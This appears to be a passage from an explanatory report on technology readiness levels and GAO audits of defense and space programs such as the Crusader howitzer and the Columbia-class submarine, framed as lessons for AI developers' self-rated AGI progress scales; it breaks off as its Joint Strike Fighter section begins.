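# Documented failures of technology readiness assessments in defense and space acquisition, and what they imply for AGI level claims

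## What a technology readiness assessment is and who audits it

A technology readiness assessment is an evidence-based review of the new technologies on which a larger system depends. A team of experts selects the technologies that matter most, examines the test results for each, and gives each one a technology readiness level (TRL), a number from 1 to 9 that records how far developers have demonstrated it. Level 1 means researchers have observed the basic principles, and level 9 means the finished system has worked on real missions. The US Defense Department and NASA have used these assessments since the 1990s to help decide whether a program to build an aircraft, a submarine or a satellite is ready for full development.

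The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for the US Congress, has examined technology maturity in major programs since the late 1990s and documented many ratings that proved too generous or incomplete. Its findings are relevant to the newer practice of AI developers rating their own systems on published scales of progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human cognitive work. Those scales resemble the TRL scale in form.

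### Origin of the scale

NASA researcher Stan Sadin devised the original seven-level scale in 1974. The levels were not formally defined until 1989, and NASA moved to nine levels in the 1990s, according to its *Technology Readiness Levels Demystified*. The National Academies' *NASA Technology Readiness Levels* instead dates the scale's introduction to the 1980s and credits a 1995 white paper with the expansion to nine levels. Mankins (1995), a white paper titled *Technology Readiness Levels*, presented the scale as a way to compare the maturity of different types of technology consistently, and noted that NASA had used it on and off in planning its space technology.

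The Defense Department introduced readiness assessments in the 1990s. Senior officials there and at NASA used the reports to judge whether a program could enter its next phase, so a scale that NASA had used to plan research also became a way to decide whether to release money.

### The nine levels

Each level combines a test setting with a test article, the thing being tested, which may be anything from a laboratory assembly to a near-final prototype. The table condenses the Defense Department's 2011 definitions, which appear in GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020). A "breadboard" is a rough working assembly that engineers build to check function, with little regard to final size or shape.

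| TRL | Test article | Test setting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None yet; researchers have reported basic principles | Published research, paper studies |
| 2 | None yet; a practical use exists as a concept | Analytic studies |
| 3 | Separate elements of the technology | Laboratory |
| 4 | Breadboard of basic components working together | Laboratory |
| 5 | Higher-fidelity breadboard with realistic supporting parts | Relevant environment |
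| 6 | Representative model or prototype | Relevant environment |
| 7 | Prototype at or near the planned system | Operational environment |
| 8 | Finished system in its final form | Expected operating conditions, in formal tests |
| 9 | Finished system in its final form | Actual missions |

The operational environment is the real conditions of use, including the aircraft, vehicle or spacecraft that will carry the technology. A relevant environment is a set of test conditions that reproduces the stresses most likely to make the technology fail. It is narrower than the operational environment and differs between technologies, because assessors base it on the aspects of real use they judge to be risky.

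Most disputes concern the steps from TRL 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7. Suppose engineers are developing an infrared seeker for a missile, and heat and vibration are the main threats to it. They reach TRL 5 by running a breadboard seeker, with its electronics spread over a bench, in a chamber that reproduces the heat and vibration of flight. For TRL 6 they can use the same chamber, but they must test a prototype that is close to the final seeker in performance, weight and volume. For TRL 7 they have to fly the prototype.

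The main difference between levels 5 and 6 is the test article, and the definitions leave room for argument about what qualifies. The Defense Department's evidence list calls for a prototype "near the desired configuration" but doesn't define how near. NASA's 2013 hardware scale calls for one that "adequately addresses all critical scaling issues", so assessors must decide what is adequate and which issues are critical.

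TRL 6 and TRL 7 differ mainly in the test setting. If salt corrosion or radio interference would disable the seeker but nobody thought to reproduce it, a TRL 6 chamber test will not reveal the problem. A flight test depends far less on that kind of foresight, but it is slower and more expensive, and for spacecraft it is often impractical before launch. GAO accepts TRL 6 in such cases but otherwise recommends TRL 7 before full development, one level above the Defense Department's threshold.

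GAO reports that the terms "simulated", "relevant" and "operational" environment often mean different things to different organizations and disciplines. In GAO's own reprint of NASA's hardware scale, the short definition of TRL 6 refers to an operational environment, while the longer description beside it refers to a relevant one.

The scale is harder to apply to software. In 2009 the Defense Department published separate definitions for software. TRL 6 requires a test on full-scale, realistic problems with partial integration into existing systems, and TRL 7 requires a prototype well integrated with operational hardware and software. The environment for information technology also includes the data a program receives and the methods of attack it must withstand. Assessors can often judge software inside a machine by watching the machine work, but a software-only system has no physical properties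 to observe. The experts GAO consulted thought the practice of rating such systems was still evolving.

### How an assessment proceeds

An assessment begins with a list that should contain every critical technology in the system. The program office, the government team that manages the program and is responsible for its cost and schedule, usually drafts it. A technology is critical if it is new or used in a new way, and the system needs it to meet its requirements within cost and schedule. This excludes new components that the system could do without and essential ones that engineers are using exactly as before. Familiar technology can become critical again when its design or surroundings change. NASA gives the example of the space shuttle's fuel cells, which were at TRL 9. A proposed major improvement to them would start at TRL 1, while the existing design would keep its rating.

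To build the list, most agencies start from the work breakdown structure, a document that divides the system into its components and tasks, and ask two sets of questions about each component. The technical questions cover novelty, such as whether engineers have modified the technology or expect it to exceed its demonstrated performance. The programmatic questions cover consequences, such as whether gaps in understanding could significantly affect cost or schedule. A component becomes a candidate if it gets at least one "yes" in each set. The assessment team then confirms or amends the list and records why it left other technologies out.

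Next, the team and the program manager agree on what will count as evidence. They decide which test articles and environments are acceptable, how many tests are enough, and whether experts must watch the tests or may rely on written records. Agreeing in advance makes it harder for either side to change the standard after the results are known.

The team then assigns each technology a level if the evidence is sufficient, or may ask for more evidence if it isn't. Occasionally it concludes that the test article or the test environment was too poor to support any rating. When a program has many critical technologies, the team may sort them into groups and give each group the level of its least mature member, because an average would hide an immature component that could delay the rest.

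The report gives each rating with its supporting evidence. Program officials check the facts and write a formal response. If they disagree with a rating, their dissent and the evidence for it go into the record. Experts told GAO that a rating stays current for one to six months, depending on how fast the technology changes.

Finally, senior officials weigh the ratings along with other information at a decision point, a formal review that determines whether a program gets the money and authority for its next phase. An immature technology, one below the level required at that point, does not automatically end the program. The officials can turn to a backup technology, order a plan to mature the existing one, or revise the cost and schedule estimates to reflect the risk. GAO considers it unacceptable to discover the immaturity and proceed as if the technology will mature on schedule by itself.

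The Navy followed a shortened version of this sequence for the Next Generation Jammer Low-Band, an aircraft pod that disrupts enemy radar. In October 2018 it awarded two contracts that required each company to demonstrate prototype technology in a relevant environment. The companies assessed their own designs component by component, and in July 2019 an independent Navy team reviewed those assessments and other information from the companies. The team's findings supported a proposal to use the middle tier pathway, a Defense Department route for prototyping or fielding a system within five years under lighter rules. GAO calls this kind of review a knowledge-building assessment because it informs managers between formal decision points.

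Documented failures have occurred at each stage of the sequence, and the following sections cover them in that order, from the list to the decision.

### Milestone B and preliminary design review

Programs pass through technology development, product development, production and operation. Assessments can take place at any time, but the one before product development matters most. In the Defense Department, full system development starts at a decision point called Milestone B. The official in charge of that decision is the milestone decision authority, usually the senior acquisition executive of the Army, Navy or Air Force.

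Federal law sets conditions for this decision in major programs. The U.S. Code's *Major defense acquisition programs* (2019) required the official to certify, based on an independent review, that the technology had been demonstrated in a relevant environment, which corresponds to TRL 6. Congress rewrote the section in December 2024. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*, requires the official to confirm only that such a demonstration was among the factors considered.

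NASA's usual checkpoint is the preliminary design review, where a project shows that its basic design can meet the requirements. Most of NASA's major projects in the years before 2020 reported reaching TRL 6 by that review, according to GAO. Defense programs also hold preliminary design reviews, which the official must also consider before Milestone B. NASA differs in that it often builds a single spacecraft, so product development may be the last phase before operation, with no production run in which to correct the design.

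Commitments become hard to reverse after these reviews, largely because the technology is no longer developed separately from the rest of the system. During technology development, a manager who finds an immature component can choose a mature alternative, ask the users to relax the requirement, or take more time. Once product development starts, engineers draw the detailed design, build more realistic prototypes and fit the components together. Replacing one component can then require changes to neighboring components, tests and contracts. The consequences also last, since production can run for more than ten years and military equipment typically stays in service for 15 to 30.

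By law, a program manager must immediately notify the milestone decision authority if changes undermine the basis for its approval, and the authority may rescind that approval. The office that gave the approval therefore also decides whether to rescind it, after the program has begun spending money based on it.

### What auditors can and cannot do

GAO works for Congress and reviews programs across the government, while an inspector general is an independent auditor inside a single agency. Both can test an assessment against published criteria. GAO's guide lists questions for this: whether the team members signed statements of independence, whether they interviewed the test officials, why they excluded certain technologies, and whether the report reached decision makers in time to be useful. A program that kept good records can answer these easily, and missing records count as an audit finding.

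An audit leads to a published report, usually with recommendations. In 2010, for example, GAO found that the Department of Energy had not systematically assessed the maturity of two key technologies for cutting carbon dioxide emissions from coal power plants. It recommended that the department develop standard benchmarks and report the results to Congress.

Neither GAO nor an inspector general can stop a program or impose a different rating. The section of Title 10 on Milestone B approval gives the milestone decision authority the power to grant or rescind it, and gives auditors no role. Auditors' influence depends on whether someone with authority acts on what they publish. Congress is well placed to do so because it controls the money. Its defense committees must receive a written record of each Milestone B decision within 15 days, and they can request an explanation or the underlying documents.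 Agencies can disagree with GAO and carry on. GAO acknowledges that some have given readiness assessments less emphasis or questioned their value.

### What a level does not measure

A TRL describes demonstrations that have already taken place and does not estimate how hard the next one will be. The effort between levels varies by technology and need not rise evenly, so being at TRL 6 of 9 does not mean a component is two thirds finished. Engineers have devised separate methods to estimate that difficulty, such as the Advancement Degree of Difficulty, which assesses the activities, cost and time needed to reach the next level and the likelihood that the work will fail.

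A rating also does not measure cost. GAO states that an assessment does not determine whether a program can meet its cost, schedule or performance goals, although the risks it identifies should inform those estimates. GAO has argued since a 1999 study that immature technology makes overruns more likely, but that claim is about program outcomes and needs separate evidence.

Other scales cover matters that TRLs omit. The *TMaF Quick Start Packet* (2026) from MITRE, a nonprofit research organization that works for the government, treats technology readiness as one of five areas that determine whether an invention reaches military users. The others include whether manufacturers can produce it at an acceptable cost and scale, and whether buyers have committed to it. The Defense Department only recently adopted a scale for how ready a technology is for people to use, which it announced in *DoD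 Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025).

Readiness is harder to judge for a whole system than for a single technology, and specialists disagree about how to do it. Many of the experts GAO consulted believe that the upper levels already cover integration, since a technology must work within a system to reach them. Other practitioners object to judging a system with many components and connections by the ratings of a few components. In 2006, researchers at Stevens Institute of Technology proposed rating each connection between technologies as well as each technology, then combining the results mathematically into a system readiness level. That method has a much shorter history of use than technology readiness levels. An ordinary assessment rates only the technologies on the list, so high ratings for all of them are no evidence about a component that the program office left off.

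## Choosing what to assess: critical technologies left off the list

Selecting the critical technologies is the second of five steps in GAO's guide. The later steps depend on it because a component that the program office leaves off the list never gets a rating. An official can leave a component off without misreporting any test, just by deciding that it is ordinary.

### Drawing up the list

The work breakdown structure for the missile with the infrared seeker might contain a guidance section, a rocket motor, control fins and a battery. The guidance section might be divided further into the seeker, a processor and their software.

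Officials then ask the technical and programmatic questions about each part. The technical questions in GAO's guide include whether the part is new, whether it will work in a different environment, and whether it could interfere with the systems around it. The programmatic questions include whether the part's requirements are uncertain and whether it directly affects a required function.

A familiar part can be a candidate critical technology. Suppose a missile's battery has flown for years in another missile, but the designers now want to put it beside the motor, where it will get much hotter. The answer to a technical question is yes because the environment is new, and the answer to a programmatic question is yes because the missile can't steer without power. Together, these answers make the battery a candidate.

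Almost every working part of a weapon affects some required function, so the programmatic questions exclude very little. Most exclusions depend on the technical questions, which use words such as "novel" and "modified" that a team can read broadly or narrowly. GAO therefore advises programs to have sufficiently independent experts guide the answers. If the assessment team can't agree on the list, the team leader decides and the report includes the dissenting views.

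The size of the parts matters too. An entry called "guidance section" could cover a proven processor and an entirely new detector, and assessors could overlook the detector because the name is familiar. Listing every lens and bracket would produce entries that nobody could usefully test alone. GAO recommends defining each critical technology at a level where engineers can test it, along with any software it needs to work. Some systems don't divide neatly into parts. The Department of Energy office that treats radioactive waste decided that a work breakdown structure could miss some of its technologies, so it works from diagrams of how material flows through a plant.

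Lists also go out of date as requirements change and designers replace components. GAO recommends selecting the critical technologies again when that happens. The most common failure it describes is poor communication, often between an organization still developing the technology and another already designing the product, when neither tells the other about changes.

### The lowest-rating rule

Under the rule that a group takes the level of its least mature member, a list of *n* technologies has the rating *R*:

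R = min(TRL₁, TRL₂, …, TRLₙ)

A hypothetical system has six critical technologies at levels 8, 7, 7, 6, 6 and 4. The group's rating is 4, two levels below the Defense Department's threshold for full development. If the program office drops the level 4 technology from the list, the group's rating rises to 6 and it passes, although nobody has built or tested anything further.

The lowest-rating rule gives a system the rating of its weakest technology, so the result depends heavily on whether that technology is on the list. Leaving it off here would have raised an average of the ratings only from about 6.3 to 6.8. Under the lowest-rating rule, dropping any of the other five technologies would leave the system's rating at 4.

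Leaving a technology off the list can raise the lowest score or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. Even honest omissions therefore don't cancel out across many programs, as random measurement errors might. The same is true of any rating set by the lowest score on a chosen list, which matters when AI developers select the capabilities they report.

Leaving a critical technology off the list is also the easiest way to overstate a program's readiness. Engineers who want to move a component legitimately from TRL 4 to TRL 6 have to build a representative prototype and test it in a relevant environment. Someone who wants to exaggerate its level has to persuade the assessors to accept weaker evidence. Leaving it off the list requires only an argument that it doesn't meet the definition of a critical technology, and the assessors may then never see its test results.

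Many assessments rate each technology separately and give no rating for the group. If an assessment leaves out a critical technology, its report has one fewer rating, and readers have no way to tell that one is missing.

### The Crusader howitzer

The Army began developing the Crusader, an automated 155-millimeter howitzer with its own resupply vehicle, in 1994. In 2000 it restructured the program to cut the howitzer's weight from about 60 tons to about 40, so that two could fit on a C-17 transport aircraft. The Army expected to spend about $11 billion in total, and the Defense Department planned to decide in April 2003 whether to begin full development.

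GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2002) describes an unusually cooperative way of choosing critical technologies. The auditors proposed a list of technologies that the Crusader needed to meet its key performance parameters, the capabilities the department considered central to the system. Engineers from the program office suggested revisions and agreed that the final list of 16 was complete. In June 2001 the two groups together rated ten of the 16 below TRL 7, the level GAO recommends.

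They also projected that eight of the ten would be at TRL 6 by April 2003. The other two, the track and the prognostics, would still be at TRL 5, short of the department's own requirement. The prognostics system forecasts breakdowns so that maintenance crews can prevent them.

In its January 2002 reply, the department objected to the track's inclusion. It questioned GAO's definition of a critical technology and noted that the track had received a TRL 5 despite many years of experience in track development. GAO answered that the program was developing a new, lighter track and that the Crusader could not meet its mobility requirement without one. It argued that a TRL measures what engineers have demonstrated for a particular application, regardless of what they have achieved in others. GAO was concerned about how much time and effort the remaining work would take, though it did not doubt that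 the track would eventually work.

GAO had the better argument about the track, because the Army's experience was with heavier designs. The department's argument about the definition was stronger. GAO had selected technologies according to whether the Crusader needed them, and its stated definition did not mention novelty, so it could have included unchanged equipment. GAO's 2020 guide requires a technology to be both needed and novel. The lighter track meets either standard.

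The 2020 guide cites the Crusader as a program whose officials failed to identify all the critical technologies, partly because of long experience with some of them. According to the 2002 audit, however, the joint list did include the track, although department officials thought it shouldn't have. The case shows how familiarity leads officials to argue for leaving a technology off the list, but it does not document a program that suffered from such an omission.

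Removing the track alone would not have changed the lowest projected rating, because the prognostics were also projected to be at TRL 5. Removing both would have raised the lowest rating to TRL 6, the department's threshold.

The Crusader's fate doesn't settle the argument either. The Congressional Research Service's *Crusader XM2001 Self-Propelled Howitzer* records that Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced his intent to terminate the program amid a dispute over whether it suited a lighter, more mobile Army. That dispute had little to do with the maturity of the howitzer's track.

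### The Columbia-class submarine

The Navy is buying 12 Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. They will replace the Ohio class, which starts to retire in 2027, and the first Columbia must be on patrol in fiscal year 2031. In 2017 the Navy estimated that developing and buying the 12 submarines would cost $128 billion.

A Navy team assessed the program's technologies in 2015, before Milestone B, and listed two as critical: a system for removing carbon dioxide from the air on board, and the stern area system, whose details are classified. GAO's *Columbia Class Submarine* (December 2017) compared the list with the department's guidance and with a 2016 draft of GAO's own guide. GAO concluded that four more technologies belonged on the list.

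| Omitted technology | The Navy team's reason | GAO's case for listing it |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated power system, which drives the submarine electrically | New and unproven, but not a "technology development effort" | The Navy had limited experience with electric drive, and a delay would affect much of the submarine |
| Propulsor and coordinated stern, which propel and steer it | Used in a new way but not unproven, and not a "technology development effort" | New designs, with a propulsor that differs in size, weight and speed of rotation from earlier ones |
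| Nuclear reactor | A separate office, Naval Reactors, manages it | A new design that must last as long as the submarine |
| Common missile compartment, which houses the missile tubes | The team did not evaluate it | Not new, but essential to the mission, and industry last built such tubes in the early 1990s |

The Navy's definition was narrower than GAO's because it required a critical technology to be a "technology development effort" as well as necessary and new or newly used. The Navy's assessment never defined that phrase. The program office said the team had drawn on a 2011 department memorandum, which directed assessors to focus on technology maturity "as opposed to engineering and integration risk". GAO found that the memorandum also directed programs to use the department's broader definition of a critical technology. Neither the memorandum nor the Navy's assessment explained where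 technology development stops and engineering begins.

This condition alone kept the integrated power system off the list, since the team had accepted that the system was new, unproven and important to the submarine's operation. The propulsor is a less clear case, because the team did not consider its use unproven. But other program office documents described propulsor performance and the coordinated stern as technology development efforts, so the Navy had classified the same work in two ways.

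The omissions probably did not change the lowest rating. The stern area system was at TRL 4, and the department approved Milestone B in January 2017 with a waiver for it. But the omissions left officials outside the Navy with less information about the rest of the submarine. The department relied on the assessment when it certified to Congress that the program had demonstrated its technologies in a relevant environment.

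Listing the power system might not have caused a problem at Milestone B. Naval Reactors officials placed its electric drive at TRL 6, which meets the department's standard but is one level below what GAO recommends. The propulsor would have been harder to approve. The Navy was still refining two designs and had not tested a representative prototype, and GAO's comments imply that the propulsor had not reached TRL 6. Listing it could have forced the department to consider a second waiver.

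The department replied that the program had met all legal and departmental standards for maturity, and that GAO's criteria would make nearly every system on a submarine a critical technology. It also rated the propulsor technology at TRL 9 because Virginia-class attack submarines already used it. GAO agreed that the technology was mature on those submarines but considered it new on the Columbia, which needed a different propulsor. The claim about nearly every system looks exaggerated, because GAO's additions brought the list to only six technologies, on a submarine that reuses more than 19,000 standard parts from the Virginia class.

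The Navy has some reasonable defenses. GAO published its draft criteria in August 2016, after the Navy's assessment. The missile compartment qualified as a critical technology only because that draft also covered technologies that weren't new but posed major cost, schedule or performance risks. The 2020 guide's definition requires novelty, so the compartment is the weakest of GAO's four examples.

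The Navy's documents listed three of the four technologies that its assessment left out as "key technical efforts," with active plans to reduce their risks. Its engineers knew about the problems, but Congress was not due another formal report on them until after the Navy had requested a further $8.7 billion for construction. GAO drafted a suggestion that Congress require earlier reports, but withdrew it after such a requirement became law on December 12, 2017, nine days before GAO published its audit.

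### Did the omitted technologies delay Columbia?

Two of them fell behind during development. In February 2017, a manufacturing defect was found in the first production-representative motor for the power system. Naval Reactors officials expected the repair to take up to nine months and rearranged the early tests to use a smaller motor. The first phase of the propulsor's design work finished a year late, which delayed large-scale testing.

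Such delays can spread to the rest of a submarine. Shipbuilders reserve space, weight, power and cooling for components that are still in development, and design the surrounding areas to match. On the earlier Seawolf class, a combat system did not fit its reservation, and the Navy had to pay to redesign part of the submarine.

Columbia also had schedule problems that no list of critical technologies would have removed. The Navy allowed 84 months to build the first submarine, less time than it had needed for any recent first-of-class submarine. GAO later identified "early design and construction challenges" as signs of schedule risk. Labor was another constraint. Around the time of the fiscal year 2024 budget request, GAO reported that the shipbuilder had assigned workers to Columbia whom it had planned to use on the Virginia class, which contributed to delays in the Virginia class.

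The evidence does not show that the omitted technologies were the main cause of delay on the submarine itself. A readiness assessment can't be relied on to predict a manufacturing defect, because TRLs don't measure how well a factory can produce a component. Late delivery would also be weak evidence of an incomplete list, because programs with complete lists can run late too. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), which covers Columbia among 104 costly programs, found persistent delays across major programs and an average of more than 12 years to deliver a capability.

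### The Space Development Agency

The Defense Department established the Space Development Agency in 2019 to build a large network of satellites in low Earth orbit, partly to detect and track missiles. The agency buys the satellites in batches called tranches and plans to award contracts for a new tranche every two years. It intends to have at least 300 to 500 satellites, and the department expects the network to cost nearly $35 billion through fiscal year 2029.

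To save time, the agency relies on contractors to adapt commercial products. One is the bus, the main body of a satellite, which houses the sensors and communications equipment. The bus also affects how well a satellite withstands radiation and how precisely it can point its equipment, and the laser links between these satellites require particularly precise pointing. Buses are nonetheless easy to regard as mature, because private companies develop them and qualify them for use in space.

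GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026) found that the agency was overestimating the readiness of some critical elements, including the bus, which needed modification for the missile-tracking mission. As a result, contractors had to do unplanned work, which added to existing schedule delays. GAO made a similar point about the Columbia propulsor, that a record in one application does not establish maturity in another. Rating the bus as a single commercial product would miss the parts that engineers had to change.

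GAO recommended that the agency conduct and document a "tailored" readiness assessment of the new critical technologies in each future tranche. According to Breaking Defense's *SDA must be more realistic about real risks in pricey satellite tracking* (2026), this would start with Tranche 3, whose launches are expected to begin in the fourth quarter of 2029. The department agreed with five of GAO's six recommendations and partly agreed with the sixth.

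The agency's approach has serious arguments in its favor. Conventional programs are slow, and the department has pointed to the agency as a possible model for reform. Each satellite lasts only about five years, so engineers can correct a weakness in a later tranche instead of living with it for decades. When GAO examined the laser links in 2025, agency officials said that the tranches were independent and that a delay in one would not delay the next. A long assessment before every contract would also be hard to fit into a two-year cycle, and a tailored one may fit more easily.

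GAO disputed how much protection this independence gives. GAO's *Space-Based Laser Communications* warned that the agency was making successive tranches more complex while relying on designs that had not yet met their initial goals. Tranches with separate schedules can still share a technical weakness. Replacing satellites often helps if the agency learns of a fault before it orders the next batch, but GAO found in 2026 that the agency was awarding new contracts regardless of how the satellites had performed. Having many satellites lets the network tolerate the loss of one, but a design flaw could affect every satellite that shares it.

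The audit links overestimated readiness to extra work and lost time, a link the Crusader case could not establish. The schedules were already late when the extra work delayed them further, so overestimated readiness explains only part of the delay.

### Listing too much

GAO also discourages program offices from listing every component as a way to avoid omissions. Its guide sets no maximum number of critical technologies, but it warns that an overly cautious list can divert resources from the technologies that need intensive work.

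Each technology on the list takes time and money to assess, because assessors have to examine its evidence and the program may have to pay for further tests. GAO generally recommends a team of three to five experts, but a long list that covers many fields needs more. If a program lists 30 components and only two are immature, it may spend much of its effort documenting the other 28. Some experts also told GAO that requiring the full process for routine self-assessments could discourage managers from doing them.

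GAO treats omitting a critical technology as more dangerous than listing too many. It warns that a missing technology could cause the whole system to fail, and that a short list gives a poor picture of how many connections between components engineers must get right. The lowest-rating rule also makes omission riskier, because leaving out the least mature technology can raise the group's rating, while adding a mature one doesn't change it. GAO's chapter on selection uses Crusader and Columbia to show the danger of omission but gives no example of a program harmed by an overly long list, so its warning against long lists is plausible but less well supported.

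Fear of listing too many technologies can encourage teams to leave out critical ones, as the department's objection to GAO's criteria for Columbia suggests. GAO advises against any arbitrary limit, even an informal one, on the number of technologies listed. It also describes a "watch item" category for technologies that are not critical now but could become a concern if conditions change. A team unsure about something like Columbia's missile compartment could list it as a watch item so that decision makers would still see it.

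GAO's other safeguard is a written reason for each exclusion, placed beside the component on the work breakdown structure. This makes questionable decisions easier to challenge. On Columbia, the Navy's team recorded enough of its reasoning for GAO to trace the power system's omission to one undefined phrase.

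## Deciding what test evidence proves a level

Once a technology is on the list, the assessment team compares its test results with the level definitions. The team must use its own judgment on four matters: how closely the test article resembles the final product, how closely the test resembles real use, how many successful tests are enough, and whether success in an earlier system carries over to a new one. Two teams can therefore rate the same technology differently even if both report every result accurately.

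### How closely the test article resembles the product

*Technology Readiness Assessments using NASA's Best Practices Guide* (Beauchamp and Frerking, 2023), a talk from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, describes two kinds of test article that are closer to the final product than a breadboard. A brassboard has approximately the right shape and is designed to survive the relevant environment. A prototype represents the final design and has been tested against that environment. NASA accepts a brassboard for TRL 5 but wants a prototype for TRL 6.

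"Approximately" and "represents" are hard to apply when the final product is too big to build for a test. One of NASA's examples is a proposed space telescope with a 6-meter mirror, made of several petals, that has to work at 30 kelvin (about −243°C). Engineers made 1-meter mirrors, each standing in for one petal, tested them at that temperature and extrapolated the results to the full mirror. NASA counts this as TRL 5. To reach TRL 6, the engineers would have to address every critical effect of size, and testing a single petal can't reveal problems in the joints between petals. Beauchamp and Frerking noted that scaling came from testing model aircraft in wind tunnels and is sometimes difficult to apply to science missions.

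The team also has to decide how much of the system the test article should include. Under NASA's rules, a component tested only in isolation can't rise above TRL 5. A whole system can still reach TRL 6 without a system test if all its new components are at TRL 5, analysis shows that the connections between them are routine, and analysts predict that the combination won't behave in unexpected ways.

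Such predictions can be wrong even when each part is mature. *Technology Readiness Level Assessment Process as Applied to NASA Earth Science Missions* (Leete, Romero and colleagues) gives the example of proven components that must stay precisely aligned in an extreme environment. Each component may deserve a high rating even though the performance of the whole system remains in doubt.

### What counts as a relevant environment

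Assessors have to choose which stresses of real use a relevant environment should reproduce. Leete and colleagues gave the example of an instrument called INFLAME, whose operational environment was an orbit 705 kilometers above the Earth for three years. Its relevant environment was vibration tests for some of the optical assemblies and thermal vacuum tests for the electronics. That choice reflects a belief about what is likely to break, and another engineer could reasonably have asked for radiation tests as well.

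Organizations make this choice differently partly because they want different things from the rating. GAO observed that researchers, program managers and systems engineers each view readiness differently. A researcher may want to know whether a principle still works outside the laboratory, while an engineer installing the device needs to know whether it will survive next to an engine.

Assessors may also have different missions in mind, so a rating that doesn't specify the mission can be correct for one project and wrong for another. According to Beauchamp and Frerking, NASA rates early technologies against a general class of mission, more developed ones against a reference mission, and those at TRL 6 or above against the requirements of one specific mission. They listed unclear requirements among the causes of inconsistent ratings at NASA, and gave the example of a technology that engineers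 had qualified for Earth orbit but not for the surface of Mars.

Industries and even individual companies have rewritten the level definitions to suit their own products. *Technology Readiness Levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) reports at least three versions of the scale in use across the divisions of Alstom, a maker of power equipment.

The boundary between a relevant and an operational environment is also uncertain. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2001) described flights of fighter electronics aboard converted commercial aircraft as tests in a relevant environment, which TRL 6 requires. But the audit's definitions give a flight in a "test bed aircraft" as an example of TRL 7, which requires an operational environment. Much of the fighter electronics was not the right size, which gave GAO a separate reason to withhold TRL 7. For equipment of the right size,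 an assessor could cite the audit to argue for either level.

### One helicopter test, two ratings

Terrain Relative Navigation, which NASA used to land its 2020 Mars rover, shows how these judgments combine. During the descent, the system locates the spacecraft by comparing pictures of the ground with a map made from orbit.

According to Beauchamp and Frerking, the technology reached TRL 4 in 2007. Engineers had recorded images and motion data on a rocket flight that imitated a Mars landing, but they ran the navigation software on the recordings afterward. In 2013 they reached TRL 5 with a prototype computer that worked in real time, connected to a commercial camera and motion sensor. In 2015 they reached TRL 6 by completing the prototype and flying it on a helicopter over varied terrain.

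Suppose two assessors review the helicopter test, and the prototype still has the commercial camera and motion sensor from 2013. The first assessor reasons that cameras and motion sensors are familiar equipment, so the new technology is the real-time matching of pictures to a map. This assessor thinks the main danger is that the matching will fail to recognize some kinds of ground, which flying over varied terrain tests. The assessor concludes that a representative prototype has worked in a relevant environment and gives it TRL 6.

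The second assessor agrees that the helicopter provides a relevant environment but has doubts about the test article. The computer can match pictures accurately only if the camera and motion sensor supply good data, and the flight versions of both sensors may have different errors. Mounting them on a spacecraft could also change their alignment. The assessor regards the whole assembly as a brassboard and gives it TRL 5.

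Both assessors have read the results correctly. They disagree about whether the camera and sensor are part of the technology, which the team could have settled before the flight. A third assessor might object that a helicopter doesn't reproduce a Mars descent. That objection would put TRL 5 in doubt too, since both levels require testing in a relevant environment. The 2013 rating could be challenged in a similar way because it rested on short-range laboratory tests, whose results engineers scaled up to Mars landing distances.

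The next rating, TRL 7, was also generous. NASA gave it after the system guided a rocket to two precise landings on Earth, although the agency defines the operational environment of space equipment as space or another planet. The system worked on Mars in 2021, so the generous ratings did no harm, but one successful landing can't show that the earlier tests were strong enough to predict it.

### How many successful tests are enough

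None of the nine definitions specifies how many tests are required, and passing a few tests is weak evidence of reliability. If a system works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, it passes *n* tests in a row with probability *pⁿ*. A system that fails three times in ten would pass two tests in a row 49 percent of the time (0.7² = 0.49). To be 95 percent confident that a system works at least nine times in ten, engineers would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05.

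Few programs can afford 29 flights of a prototype, so assessors combine a few full tests with component tests and analysis, and must decide how much weight to give each. A TRL of 6 or 7 shows that the technology has worked in certain conditions, but not how often it will work.

Olechowski and colleagues found that the guidelines didn't explain what to do when a technology passes some tests and fails others, or whether a test should reproduce ordinary or worst-case conditions. A risk manager at the aircraft maker Bombardier told them that reviewers read the same definition but interpret it differently, so one may ask for a specific test while another thinks a simulation would be enough.

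Long missions pose a similar problem. For TRL 6, NASA wants tests showing that a technology can withstand whatever limits its life, such as wear. Engineers don't have to complete full life tests until TRL 8. An instrument for a three-year mission can therefore reach TRL 6 before anyone has run it for three years.

### Moving proven technology to a new setting

A program can avoid a lot of testing by reusing a technology that already works elsewhere. But officials and auditors often disagree about how much of the earlier record still applies, as they did over the Crusader's track and the Columbia's propulsor.

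Under a flowchart in NASA's Systems Engineering Handbook, which Olechowski and colleagues reproduced, a unit is at TRL 9 only if an identical unit has operated in the same configuration and environment. If the identical unit operated in the same environment but in a different configuration, the rating is TRL 5, even though the unit itself has not changed.

The handbook implies that when engineers replace one part of a TRL 9 vehicle with a less mature part, the whole vehicle drops to the lower level. A NASA official told Olechowski and colleagues that the agency was still considering this case, and the researchers concluded that users of the scale didn't generally agree.

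An engineering manager at the oil company BP described a blowout preventer, a device that seals an oil well in an emergency, whose new valves were at TRL 3 because nobody had tested them undersea. The lowest-rating rule put the entire preventer at TRL 3, which alarmed senior managers. The manager said a test in a pressure chamber could have raised the valves to TRL 5 quickly and with little effort.

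NASA limits the number of such cases by excluding what it calls "standard engineering" from the ratings. A new design qualifies if it stays within the range of similar designs that have worked in space-like conditions. Well-validated analysis can replace a test in areas such as structures, heat control and circuit layout. NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center has a similar convention for electronics. Engineers may give a box TRL 6 and label it "No New Technology" if they can build it from flight-qualified parts by conventional methods.

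These rules prevent much needless testing, since engineers can predict fairly well how a familiar circuit will behave. But if an engineer wrongly judges a design to be similar to earlier ones, the project may skip the test that would have revealed the mistake. Misjudged familiarity also affected the selection of critical technologies. Leete and colleagues reported that instrument teams were confused about what counted as new technology, and recommended separate labels for new technology, advanced engineering, standard engineering and equipment with a flight record.

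### The Joint Strike Fighter

In 2001 the Defense Department was about to choose between Boeing and Lockheed Martin to develop the Joint Strike Fighter, later named the F-35. It planned to spend about $200 billion on developing and buying some 3,000 aircraft. Full development alone would take about eight years and cost about $20 billion. The department had intended to reduce technical risk to a low level before starting it.

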